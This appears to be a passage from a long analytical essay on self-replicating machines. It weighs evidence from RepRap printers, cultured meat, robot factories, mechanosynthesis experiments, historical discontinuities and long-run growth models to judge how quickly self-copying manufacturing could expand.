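No machine has yet behaved like the ones in these models, but several technologies copy themselves at least in part. A 3D printer can print many of its own plastic parts, robots help to build robots, and living cells copy themselves completely. Some of these have been on sale for decades, long enough to check whether self-copying made goods cheap, moved production into homes or led to runaway growth.

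### The printer that printed its own parts

In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper: Manufacturing for the Masses*, the engineer Adrian Bowyer (2006) proposed a 3D printer that would make most of its own parts. It would build objects from thin layers of melted plastic. Bowyer described it as an instance of von Neumann's universal constructor. The project, RepRap, gave its designs away. An owner could print a set of parts for a friend, who would buy the motors and electronics, assemble the machine and print a set for somebody else.

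The first RepRap 3D printer worked in 2007. *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, an early University of Bath study, reported that the printer made 48 percent of its copy's parts, excluding fasteners. The study attributed the low figure to a modular design with spare capacity, which made the printer easier to develop. It predicted 67 percent in the near future, and 94 percent once the printer had three new heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer. RepRap's website later gave a figure of 70 percent, close to the first prediction, and said that the printer would make circuitry next, though not chips. No widely used model came near 94 percent.

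These percentages count parts regardless of their value, so they overstate how much of itself the machine can make. Suppose a printer contains $400 of parts, of which the printed brackets and gears are worth $20. Its closure by value is only 5 percent, and by the closure formula a given supply of motors and circuit boards would be enough for about 5 percent more printers than if the machine printed nothing. People also had to do all of RepRap's assembly. Its designers intended this and compared it to a partnership between species, in which the printer makes useful things and its owner helps it reproduce.

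The RepRap printer spread quickly at first. Jones, Haufe and colleagues estimated in *RepRap* (2011) that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. Starting from one machine, that takes about 12 doublings, or an average of one every two and a half months. But the team had estimated about 2,500 machines after a year and a half, so the population less than doubled in the following year. Growth was more likely limited by the number of people willing to spend days building and adjusting a printer than by a shortage of parts the printer couldn't make, since motors and circuit boards were plentiful.

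Companies then removed most of that work. After an important patent on the process expired in 2009, dozens of firms began to sell printers based on RepRap designs, first as kits and later as finished machines. They had little reason to print the parts. If a bracket takes an hour to print and 30 seconds to mould, one moulding machine can make as many brackets as 120 printers. A $10,000 mould adds only ten cents to the cost of each bracket if it makes 100,000 of them, but someone making a single printer would have to pay the full $10,000. One firm, Prusa Research in Prague, kept using printers to make parts for new printers, but it did so in a factory with several hundred of them.

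Chinese factories now make nearly all the world's cheap printers. *AM Asia Watch* reports that China exported 2.46 million 3D printers in the first four months of 2026, up 44.7 percent on a year earlier. At that rate, China exports as many printers in about five hours as the RepRap team counted in two and a half years. Four Chinese companies shipped 88 percent of the printers priced below $2,500 in the first quarter, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bambu Lab overtakes Creality as the world's top-selling budget 3D printer brand* reports that the largest, Bambu Lab, had 37 percent of that market in 2025. Bambu Lab's basic models cost roughly $200 to $300.

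### What people expected of home printers

Two forecasts from the early years are specific enough to check. Lipson and Kurman (2010) argued in *Factory@Home*, a report for the White House science office, that personal manufacturing was where personal computing had been in the 1970s. They thought several trends were bringing the machines to a "tipping point" at which they would be cheap, reliable, easy to use and versatile enough for ordinary people. They suggested that home machines might make complicated objects such as integrated electronic devices within a few years, and that personal manufacturing could partly reverse the outsourcing of production.

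The printers did become cheap and fairly easy to use, though it took most of the next 15 years. They still don't make electronic devices. Outsourcing has continued, and buyers in rich countries now import the printers themselves from China. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) compares China's position in consumer printers to Japan's dominance of consumer electronics in the 1980s.

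Strategy+Business' *A Skeptic's Guide to 3D Printing*, from about 2013, replied to much wilder claims, including an investment adviser's prediction that 3D printing would close 112,000 Chinese factories. Its main argument was that home users paid far more for raw materials than factories did. A home user paid $48 for a kilogram of plastic on a spool, while a moulding plant bought resin by the tanker for a fraction of that. The plastic in a home-made object could therefore cost more than the finished product from a factory on the other side of the world. The guide predicted that successful designs would start on printers and move to mass production.

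That has held up well. The *Wohlers Report*, an annual survey of the industry, put revenue from 3D printing of all kinds at nearly $15 billion in 2024. That equals about 0.1% of the more than $16 trillion of value that manufacturing adds worldwide each year. 3D printing is valuable when each item is different or the production run is short, as with hearing-aid shells, dental models, prototypes and some aircraft parts.

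The sceptics' predictions about the printers themselves were less accurate. They expected the cost to fall slowly, as it had for gas cookers, because few households would want a printer and most of the components were already mature. The article mentioned sales of millions of printers a year only as what would happen if its doubts proved wrong. The industry has now reached that level, although hobbyists are not the only buyers. CONTEXT attributes much of the growing demand to "print farms", businesses that run large numbers of cheap printers and sell what they make. An operator who looks after 200 printers can buy plastic in bulk and notice a failed print quickly. So even small, general-purpose desktop machines can end up being run together in large numbers.

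RepRap is good evidence against one version of the home-production argument, because factory-made printers still won even though the design was free, copying was legal, and thousands of enthusiasts wanted it to work. It is much weaker evidence about a machine with high closure, meaning one that can make nearly all of its own parts. Moulded brackets beat printed ones because moulding was faster and the buyer did not have to assemble anything. A nanofactory that finished a complete copy overnight without human help would have neither disadvantage.

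### Cells in steel tanks

Living cells come much closer to that description. In good conditions the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, brewer's yeast about every two hours and many animal cells about once a day. They assemble themselves and need only food and suitable surroundings, with no bought-in parts. Industry uses them to make beer, citric acid, insulin, enzymes and many other products, so they are a good test of Burkhead's doubt that self-copying is enough to make a product cheap.

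In the 1960s and 1970s, many companies expected microbes to become a major source of cheap protein. The British firm ICI built a fermenter of about 1.5 million litres at Billingham, in north-east England, to grow bacteria on methanol made from natural gas and sell them, dried, as an animal feed called Pruteen. The biology worked, and the plant began production around 1980. But although the bacteria copied themselves, ICI still had to pay for the methanol. Energy had become expensive and soya meal remained cheap, so Pruteen could not compete, and ICI gave it up later in the decade.

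Cultured meat, which consists of animal cells grown in tanks, would be expensive to produce even though its cells can in theory multiply quickly. A single animal cell weighs a few billionths of a gram. If it and its descendants divided once a day, they would weigh a kilogram after 38 days and 10,000 tonnes after about two months. In *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021), the chemical engineer David Humbird estimated that growing cells on an industrial scale would cost about $37 a kilogram in tanks that receive extra nutrients as the cells grow, and about $51 in tanks with a continuous flow of fresh liquid. These are factory costs for a wet mass of cells that still has to be made into food, whereas chicken costs a few dollars a kilogram wholesale.

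Food for the cells is a large part of the expense. Many microbes can live on sugar and simple salts, but animal cells also need purified amino acids and proteins called growth factors, which trigger cell division. Animal cells also waste some of their food, and their waste products slow their growth.

Equipment is expensive because the whole plant has to be sterile to prevent contamination, to a standard closer to a drug factory than a brewery. Animal cells take a day to double. In that time, one bacterium that got into a tank and divided every half hour could go through 48 doublings and become about 280 trillion, if the food lasted. Under the two-thirds rule, a bigger tank should still be cheaper per litre, but animal cells are fragile, and stirring enough oxygen into a very large tank without damaging them is difficult. Humbird assumed tanks of about 20,000 litres, whereas microbes can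 grow in tanks more than ten times as large.

The Dutch consultancy CE Delft was far more optimistic in a study also from 2021. It calculated that a plant making 10,000 tonnes a year might bring the cost down to about $6.50 a kilogram by 2030 if growth factors became enormously cheaper, the cells grew better and investors accepted a slow return. The two studies differ mainly on inputs and equipment that the cells can't make. Neither result depends much on the cells' ability to copy themselves, which both studies assume.

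Some of this industry's products are cheap. Baker's yeast costs little because it grows fast on molasses, a by-product of sugar making, and can be grown in fairly simple equipment. Anyone can grow yeast at home, as home brewers and people who keep a sourdough starter do. But most people still buy their beer and bread from breweries and bakeries, which have bigger tanks and ovens. Being able to copy the essential ingredient for free has not moved much production into the home, because growing the yeast was only a small part of the work.

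A nanofactory might escape some of these limits. Its designers want it to build its own casing, pumps and power supply, whereas cells grown in a tank don't build the tank or its equipment. Bacteria also could not feed on a sealed machine full of rigid parts. But a nanofactory would need clean feedstock and protection from stray molecules. Phoenix put off estimating the cost of the feedstock, which the experience with cultured meat suggests could be a major expense.

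### Robots that build robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has used robots to make robots since the early 1980s. Its factories near Mount Fuji became a standard example of "lights-out" manufacturing, in which machines run with nobody present. Robots load metal castings into machine tools, take out the finished pieces, assemble motors and handle parts during testing. By the early 2000s, some of the lines could reportedly run for up to 30 days without supervision.

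FANUC makes its own motors and controllers, so it makes more of each robot than most of its competitors do. It still buys the precision gears for the joints, which must carry heavy loads with almost no play, from specialist firms such as Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive. It also buys chips, bearings, cables and raw castings. People design the robots, maintain the production lines and do fiddly jobs such as threading cables through an arm.

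FANUC built its first robot in 1974 and its millionth in 2023, 49 years later. If each robot had made one copy of itself every year, the total would have passed a million in 20 years. This is poor evidence that robot production can't grow faster, because FANUC sold nearly all its robots to other companies, mostly to weld cars and move goods, and made only as many as those companies would buy. The example does show that a factory can automate most of the visible work of making its product for four decades without its output growing explosively.

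Humanoid robots have revived the idea of self-replicating manufacturing, since a machine with hands might do the jobs that people still do. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory called BotQ, with a first production line able to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. Figure planned to make the robots' main components itself and to use its own humanoids on the line. Another American company, Apptronik, agreed with the manufacturer Jabil that Apptronik's robots would eventually help build more of themselves in Jabil's plants.

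Tesla set the most ambitious targets. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected the company to build several thousand Optimus humanoids that year. In April, Musk said that Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets were holding up production. China makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which strengthen the dozens of small electric motors in a humanoid. Tesla fell well short of its target for several reasons, including trouble with the robot's hands. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still at the research stage and not yet doing significant work in Tesla's factories.

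The magnets are a real example of a part that accounts for little of a product's value but can stop a whole production line when it is missing. Humanoids are also almost the opposite of the RepRap printer, which could make some of its parts but could not assemble itself. A humanoid might one day assemble robots, but it can't make a magnet, a gear or a chip. It would supply labour, which the usual measures of closure leave out. If humanoids became good at ordinary factory work, they could also work for the suppliers of gears and magnets, which would matter far more for growth than using a few of them to assemble more humanoids.

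### Placing atoms by force

Molecular manufacturing has the largest gap between forecast and result. In 2007 more than 50 people, including Phoenix, Treder and Anissimov, wrote eight stories about the near future for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*. The organisers' one rule was that nanofactories, each able to build a duplicate in less than a day, should arrive by 2022. The introduction says the stories are not predictions, but it also calls a 15-year timetable "arguably optimistic" and "by no means outrageous", and says people could expect the technology relatively soon.

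In 2022, nobody had anything close to a nanofactory. Freitas and Merkle had started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to finish the early stages by 2023 and to see commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its published work was theoretical. The one experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond surfaces and got only a few poor images, so it moved to silicon. The collaboration's website now uses the past tense to describe its goal of building a nanofactory.

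Experiments have since improved greatly. The best results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that employs or works with dozens of researchers, including Freitas and Merkle. It practises mechanosynthesis, the making of chosen chemical bonds by pushing molecules together in exactly the right place. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) explains the method.

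An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between the two. The needle is a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its point are arranged, and the arrangement can change during use. CBN reversed this setup. The moving part is a silicon chip with a flat, clean area at its tip, and the needles are tall molecules standing on the surface below. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage for a body and a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped with iodine. The molecules all have the same structure, so the researchers know how the atoms in each needle are arranged.

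To place some carbon, the researchers first find a molecule that is standing upright and use it to image the chip. They remove the iodine with a voltage, which leaves the carbon ready to react. Then they line the molecule up with the chosen spot, switch the voltage off and bring the chip and molecule together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. At some point a bond forms, and the carbon stays on the chip when they pull it away. They check the result with a fresh molecule, which they can then use for the next step.

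With this method, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four atoms, and built two such chains side by side. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, concentrated on removing silicon atoms, and took away about ten in sequence to make an L. The three papers report these success rates:

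| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared spot | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove one silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

The last row is the most encouraging. On bare silicon, the original molecule left its carbon behind about as often as it pulled a silicon atom out. Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom in the molecule's cage with carbon and shortened its legs, predicting that the change would help, and the new molecule removed silicon every time. They performed a hundred of those operations at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and the rest at 4 kelvin. In one case they noticed a stray atom and removed it, which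 is a simple form of error correction.

### How far that is from a factory

The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that molecular tools would be too fat to work in such small spaces and too sticky to let go of their atoms. *Mechanosynthesis*, Biostasis' commentary on the three papers, concludes that their results substantially support Drexler against these objections. That seems right for the few reactions tested, where the tools reach their targets and let go. The commentary also notes that the longest carbon chain so far has four atoms, that the operations happen one at a time, and that each tool changes when it is used.

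Reliability is still far too low for a large machine. Building the two four-atom chains takes four successful steps, and at the reported rates all four would succeed about 70 percent of the time. If each step succeeded 97 percent of the time, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about one time in 20. Even the perfect score of 100 successes in a row is compatible with a true failure rate of 3 percent. Drexler had suggested an error rate of one in a trillion. Checking and repair could make up part of the difference, but they take time.

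Speed is an even bigger problem. AZoNano describes an Oak Ridge experiment in which an AI system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb pattern over 25 hours. It needed about 900 moves of roughly a minute each, and a person still had to repair the microscope's tip from time to time. The experiment gives an idea of the pace of such work, although it was not mechanosynthesis, because the system nudged whole molecules across copper with an electric current. At one operation a minute, placing the billion atoms of Drexler's replicator would take about 1,900 years. Drexler's estimate of 17 minutes assumed a rate 60 million times as high.

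CBN's tools also cannot copy themselves. Chemists make the molecules in bulk by ordinary methods, and technicians make the silicon chips by etching and heating. This is partly an advantage, because chemistry can supply trillions of identical tools, but there are too few moving chips and microscopes to use them. A later version might have thousands of chips working in parallel, all built in a conventional factory. It could become useful for making sensors or parts of quantum computers while its closure stayed near zero.

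### What the missed dates mean

The 2022 date passed without the prediction coming true, as did the earlier dates from Phoenix and Drexler. But Ventura also quotes a 1991 book in which Drexler and two co-authors wrote of the timing, "No one knows."

None of this shows whether the eventual arrival would be abrupt, because the world's nanofactory output up to 2026 would be zero either way. If a laboratory built the first working fabricator in 2060 and it could make all of its own parts in 12 hours, a chart of that output would be flat for decades and then almost vertical. The chart would curve upwards slowly if the fabricator could make only a twentieth of its parts.

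The delay is still weak evidence about how quickly nanofactories would copy themselves. Some of the people who expected nanofactories by 2022 also estimated their copying time, and both estimates assumed that complicated molecular machines would work more or less as designed. Moriarty's ten months with diamond are a small example of that assumption failing in the laboratory. Anyone who becomes less confident in the date should probably become somewhat less confident in the copying time too.

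3D printers improved in public and paid their way because even a poor one was worth buying, but mechanosynthesis has no such market yet. CBN depends on its parent company, which prints banknotes, and on a grant from the Canadian government. If that continues, molecular manufacturing could go through most of its development without affecting prices, and it might show up late in economic statistics.

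## How often past technologies arrived in a jump

Self-replicating machines have too short a record to show whether a mature one would arrive suddenly. But researchers can use historical data on ships, bridges, guns and explosives to count how often progress jumped in other technologies. Economists have also studied the growth of the whole economy, which seems to have sped up enormously at least twice.

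### Counting the jumps

The most thorough count of past jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, which started it to find out whether AI might improve abruptly and expanded it until 2020. The investigation followed 38 trends and measured each advance by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If a new machine raises it to 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

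The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years. They called it robust if, in a researcher's judgement, it plainly broke with a clear earlier trend. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, and 39 of these were large. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
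| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
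| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Working temperature | 140 |

None of the ten concerns the cost of making things. Grace (2020) noted in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were most common in less important features of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. That would make a sudden fall in the cost of goods less likely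 than a sudden record for speed or size, though few of the 38 trends measured cost directly.

The size of a jump also depends on what people should have expected from past trends. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If British warships had kept growing at a steady rate, they would have taken about 400 more years to reach its size. But their growth had been accelerating, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that accounts for this. Its owners never filled its holds, and roughly forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

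### How the choice of cases affects the rate

About 32 percent of the trends AI Impacts (2019) examined contained a large, robust jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They regard their figures as a loose upper bound.

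Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged, mostly from Wikipedia articles, that 12 of them had seen a big jump. If a third of those would pass the stricter test, about 8 percent of technologies have had a large, robust jump. The estimate is rough and depends on how broadly one defines a technology. For example, the list included both "robotics" and "condoms", though robotics is a much broader category and so has many more chances to contain a jump.

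The yearly rate of jumps is low. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years, which would give a 3 percent chance in any 30-year period. For technologies that jump at some point, Sempere's estimate was closer to 1 percent a year, or about 26 percent over 30 years. These rates are a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known about a technology, but they are weak evidence about a machine that can copy itself, since none of the 38 trends involved one.

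One reader of Sempere's post thought the exercise nearly useless, because almost any development looks continuous once someone has gathered enough data about it. The reader asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous for the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had improved their ships over generations, but the Aztecs encountered the result all at once. Steady progress in the leading country can therefore be a sudden shock elsewhere, if the lead is long enough.

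### Slow progress that meets a threshold

Some of the ten jumps happened because a technology improved gradually in one respect but could not set a record until it was good enough in another. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909, but it could not fly far. Aeroplanes kept getting faster before they had the range to cross the ocean. The first to cross without stopping was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the transatlantic speed record reflected 16 years of progress in aeroplane speed all at once.

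Missiles followed the same pattern. An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cross an ocean unless it is travelling very fast when it starts to coast. Grace pointed out that anyone comparing the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

Closure could matter in the way that range did for aeroplanes. While a shortage of one part limited the number of robots, faster copying would add little to growth. Once the robots could make that part, all the accumulated progress would count. Outsiders could foresee this if they knew both the copying time and which parts the robots still couldn't make, but a company might well keep that information secret.

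Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a first jump in manufacturing would be a warning of faster progress to come.

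### From better machines to more output

A technology can break a performance record by a huge margin without making anything cheaper. The first nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight, while explosives had improved only about fourfold over the previous thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the cost of the same amount of explosive energy, in 2014 dollars.

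| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more early atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned US weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The comparison is rough because the conventional figures exclude bomb casings, but it shows no sudden saving in 1945. Armies wanted the new bombs because one aeroplane could destroy a city. They might likewise buy the first nanofactories well before the machines reached the cost threshold for ordinary goods.

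Civilian output can take much longer to respond. James Watt patented a far more efficient steam engine in 1769. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated that English productivity grew by 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The faster growth therefore began about 40 years after the patent and was still only half a percent a year. Steam was one cause among several, and many mill owners already had water wheels that worked. Grace found that American cotton production was rising just as fast before Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 as after it, and people went on using other methods for at least sixty years.

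Some of this delay came from building new equipment, which self-copying machines would do faster. Owners would still have to redesign products, retrain workers and find buyers.

### Three speeds of growth

Hanson thinks that almost no invention changes the growth rate of the whole economy, and that farming and industry were the exceptions. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular article in IEEE Spectrum, he notes that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with no visible burst from computers or anything else.

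Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. The best fit had three periods, or "modes", each with its own steady doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the doubling time Hanson's model gives for the industrial growth mode. The model treats the change to industry as unfinished, with the new mode overtaking the old one only in 2020. Hanson's popular article instead uses the observed doubling time of about 15 years.

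Hanson combined an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two add up. A higher value makes the changeover sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The fit gave 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farmers and employed workers they no longer needed. By the same reasoning, robot factories that bought parts from ordinary firms would probably bring a smoother change than factories that needed only sand and sunlight.

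Each growth mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If the next speed-up were similar, the economy would double every one to two weeks. Hanson based this on only three speed-ups, and one of them was the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. A rival version of the model fitted the data almost as well. It split industry into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, and gave a next doubling time of 18 days to four years. The estimate of one to two weeks therefore depends heavily on counting the industrial revolution as one event.

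Hanson also observed that each earlier transition took much less time than the economy had been taking to double. The change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries. A comparable change today would take less than about 15 years, so it could be sudden by a legislature's standards even if it followed the old pattern.

Hanson did not expect nanotechnology to cause a jump in economic growth, because it would only make manufacturing equipment cheaper. He thought machines that could replace human labour were a much better candidate, because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. A factory that copied itself but still needed technicians would probably not be enough.

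### Doubts about the long record

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC. Hanson's figures come mostly from the economist Brad DeLong, who derived them from population estimates. Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the figures before 1500 in the most widely used source are little more than guesses for most countries. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six datasets and describes the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. Some of the guesses also reflect their makers' ideas about how populations grow, so a curve may fit them well only because it matches those ideas.

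A regular pattern is also hard to establish from two or three transitions. In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky saw no strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern in timing or speed, but still thought Hanson's projection was a reasonable best guess.

The main rival theory has no separate modes. In it, a bigger economy has more people and more ideas, so it grows faster, and growth speeds up continuously. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model of this kind to output since 10,000 BC, with random shocks added. Without the shocks, its core is

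growth rate = s × (size of economy)^B

where s is a constant. If B were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman's estimate was 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46 percent each time the economy doubles. The farming and industrial revolutions then look like ripples on a single trend. The trend also reaches infinite output, most likely around 2047.

Roodman knew this was impossible and took it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had published a model of the same type, which predicted that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

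*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) tests a model of smoothly accelerating growth, with mixed results, by fitting it to the data up to each date and checking the next figure against its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so the industrial revolution was more abrupt than smooth acceleration implies. Growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. According to Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took about 1,000 years to double starting from the year 0, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and later ones have been longer.

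In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence of continuous acceleration before the industrial revolution, and thought a single step up in growth fitted at least as well. Christiano replied that throwing out bad data does not favour steps either, that a model with three growth modes has more parameters to adjust, and that the better data since 1500 show growth speeding up over centuries. More recent work suggests a mixture of steps and gradual acceleration. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) found no productivity growth in England before 1600, which looks like a step. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) reports that world population grew at a steady exponential rate until about 3000 BC, after which growth accelerated.

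Garfinkel's caution seems right for the period before 1500. Both theories allow for another speed-up, but neither is good evidence for a doubling time of weeks or implies that one owner would control the growth.

### Chain reactions and computers

A nuclear chain reaction has a true physical threshold. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is above one, the reaction grows by itself. If k is below one, it dies out unless neutrons keep arriving from outside. The reaction then multiplies a steady outside supply by 1 / (1 − k), just as closure increases how much can be built from a fixed supply of bought-in parts.

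A chain reaction can grow slowly even after it crosses the threshold for sustaining itself. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor layer by layer and predicted from the rising neutron counts when it would sustain itself. Each atom that split caused, on average, only slightly more than one other to split, so the reactor's power doubled about every two minutes, and the team shut it down at half a watt. In a bomb, that average is far higher and each generation of splits takes about ten billionths of a second. Rivals would likewise have time to respond after a self-copying factory crossed its growth threshold if it doubled every year, but might not if it doubled every 12 hours.

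Nuclear bombs also arrived suddenly for a second reason. Grace (2015) explains in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear fuel stores roughly 100,000 times as much energy by weight as chemical fuel, and that a bomb with too little material does not explode at all. Engineers therefore could not start with a weak version and improve it. Even a later American nuclear weapon with the force of only ten tons of TNT, which a commenter raised as an objection, was far more powerful for its weight than any chemical explosive.

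Self-replicating machines have no such gap. A factory with 90 percent closure is already useful, whereas a bomb with 90 percent of a critical mass would not work. Even full closure would not guarantee good or cheap products. For example, Hall's crude laboratory nanofactory, which could barely copy itself, is at least conceivable.

In these respects the machines are more like computers. German, British and American engineers all built early computers between 1941 and 1945. Computing power per dollar then doubled every couple of years for decades, and engineers used each generation of computers to design the next. The United States led for most of that time but never gained a lasting, decisive lead, partly because its firms sold computers abroad and bought parts and equipment from foreign suppliers. Self-replicating machines would probably spread in a similar way as long as they needed outside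 parts, new designs and paying customers.

Full closure would weaken that resemblance. Computer makers had to sell their machines to pay for the next generation, and every sale gave somebody else a computer. The owner of a factory that could make all of its own parts would still need land, energy and materials to expand, but would not need customers and could keep every copy of the factory.

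## Growth rates calculated from today's industry

Industry as a whole can already make nearly all of its own equipment but not workers, and without more workers a second set of factories would stand idle. Since 2025 several researchers have used industrial statistics to estimate how fast production could grow if that limit disappeared. They assume that AI can do the mental work and robots the physical work in every job that production requires. Most otherwise assume ordinary machines and materials.

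Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the think tank Forethought, divide this growth into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, monitoring them through cameras and advising them in real time. In the second, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. In the third, very small machines build nearly anything physics allows. Forethought's later podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial growth to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and to be slower than that speedup. A new AI model can run as millions of copies almost at once, but a million robots would take years to build.

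They estimate that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold. Good advice would roughly double the output of the average worker, better organisation would triple the output of the average firm, and people who had lost office jobs would double the number of manual workers. The estimate is probably too high. The best firms do better partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Extra workers also need equipment, and a car plant with perfect managers and twice the staff would still have the same number of presses.

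### How long machines take to earn their own cost

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robots' doubling time in two ways. One starts from American manufacturing as it is. In 2022 it added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials it bought, using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. If all that value had gone into new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years:

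doubling time = value of equipment / value added per year = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Robots could run the plants at night, and AI might manage the plants better, which would shorten the doubling time. Slow construction and the cost of the robots would lengthen it. Davidson and Hadshar's final estimate is a year or less.

The other estimate assumes that capable humanoid robots suddenly become available. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for another robot in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of use. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owner would need a second factory within a year and could no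 longer spread the cost in this way. The added factory cost and the difficulty of building factories in weeks raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI design work lowers it to about one.

Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough, and its estimates are inconsistent. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years". Either would be a big change, since the world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double, though solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled in about two years.

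Neither method follows the supply chain very far. A robot factory that could reproduce itself in a year would still run short of steel if a steelworks took five years to do the same. Calculating the growth rate of the whole chain requires working out what each industry needs from every other.

### The von Neumann growth rate

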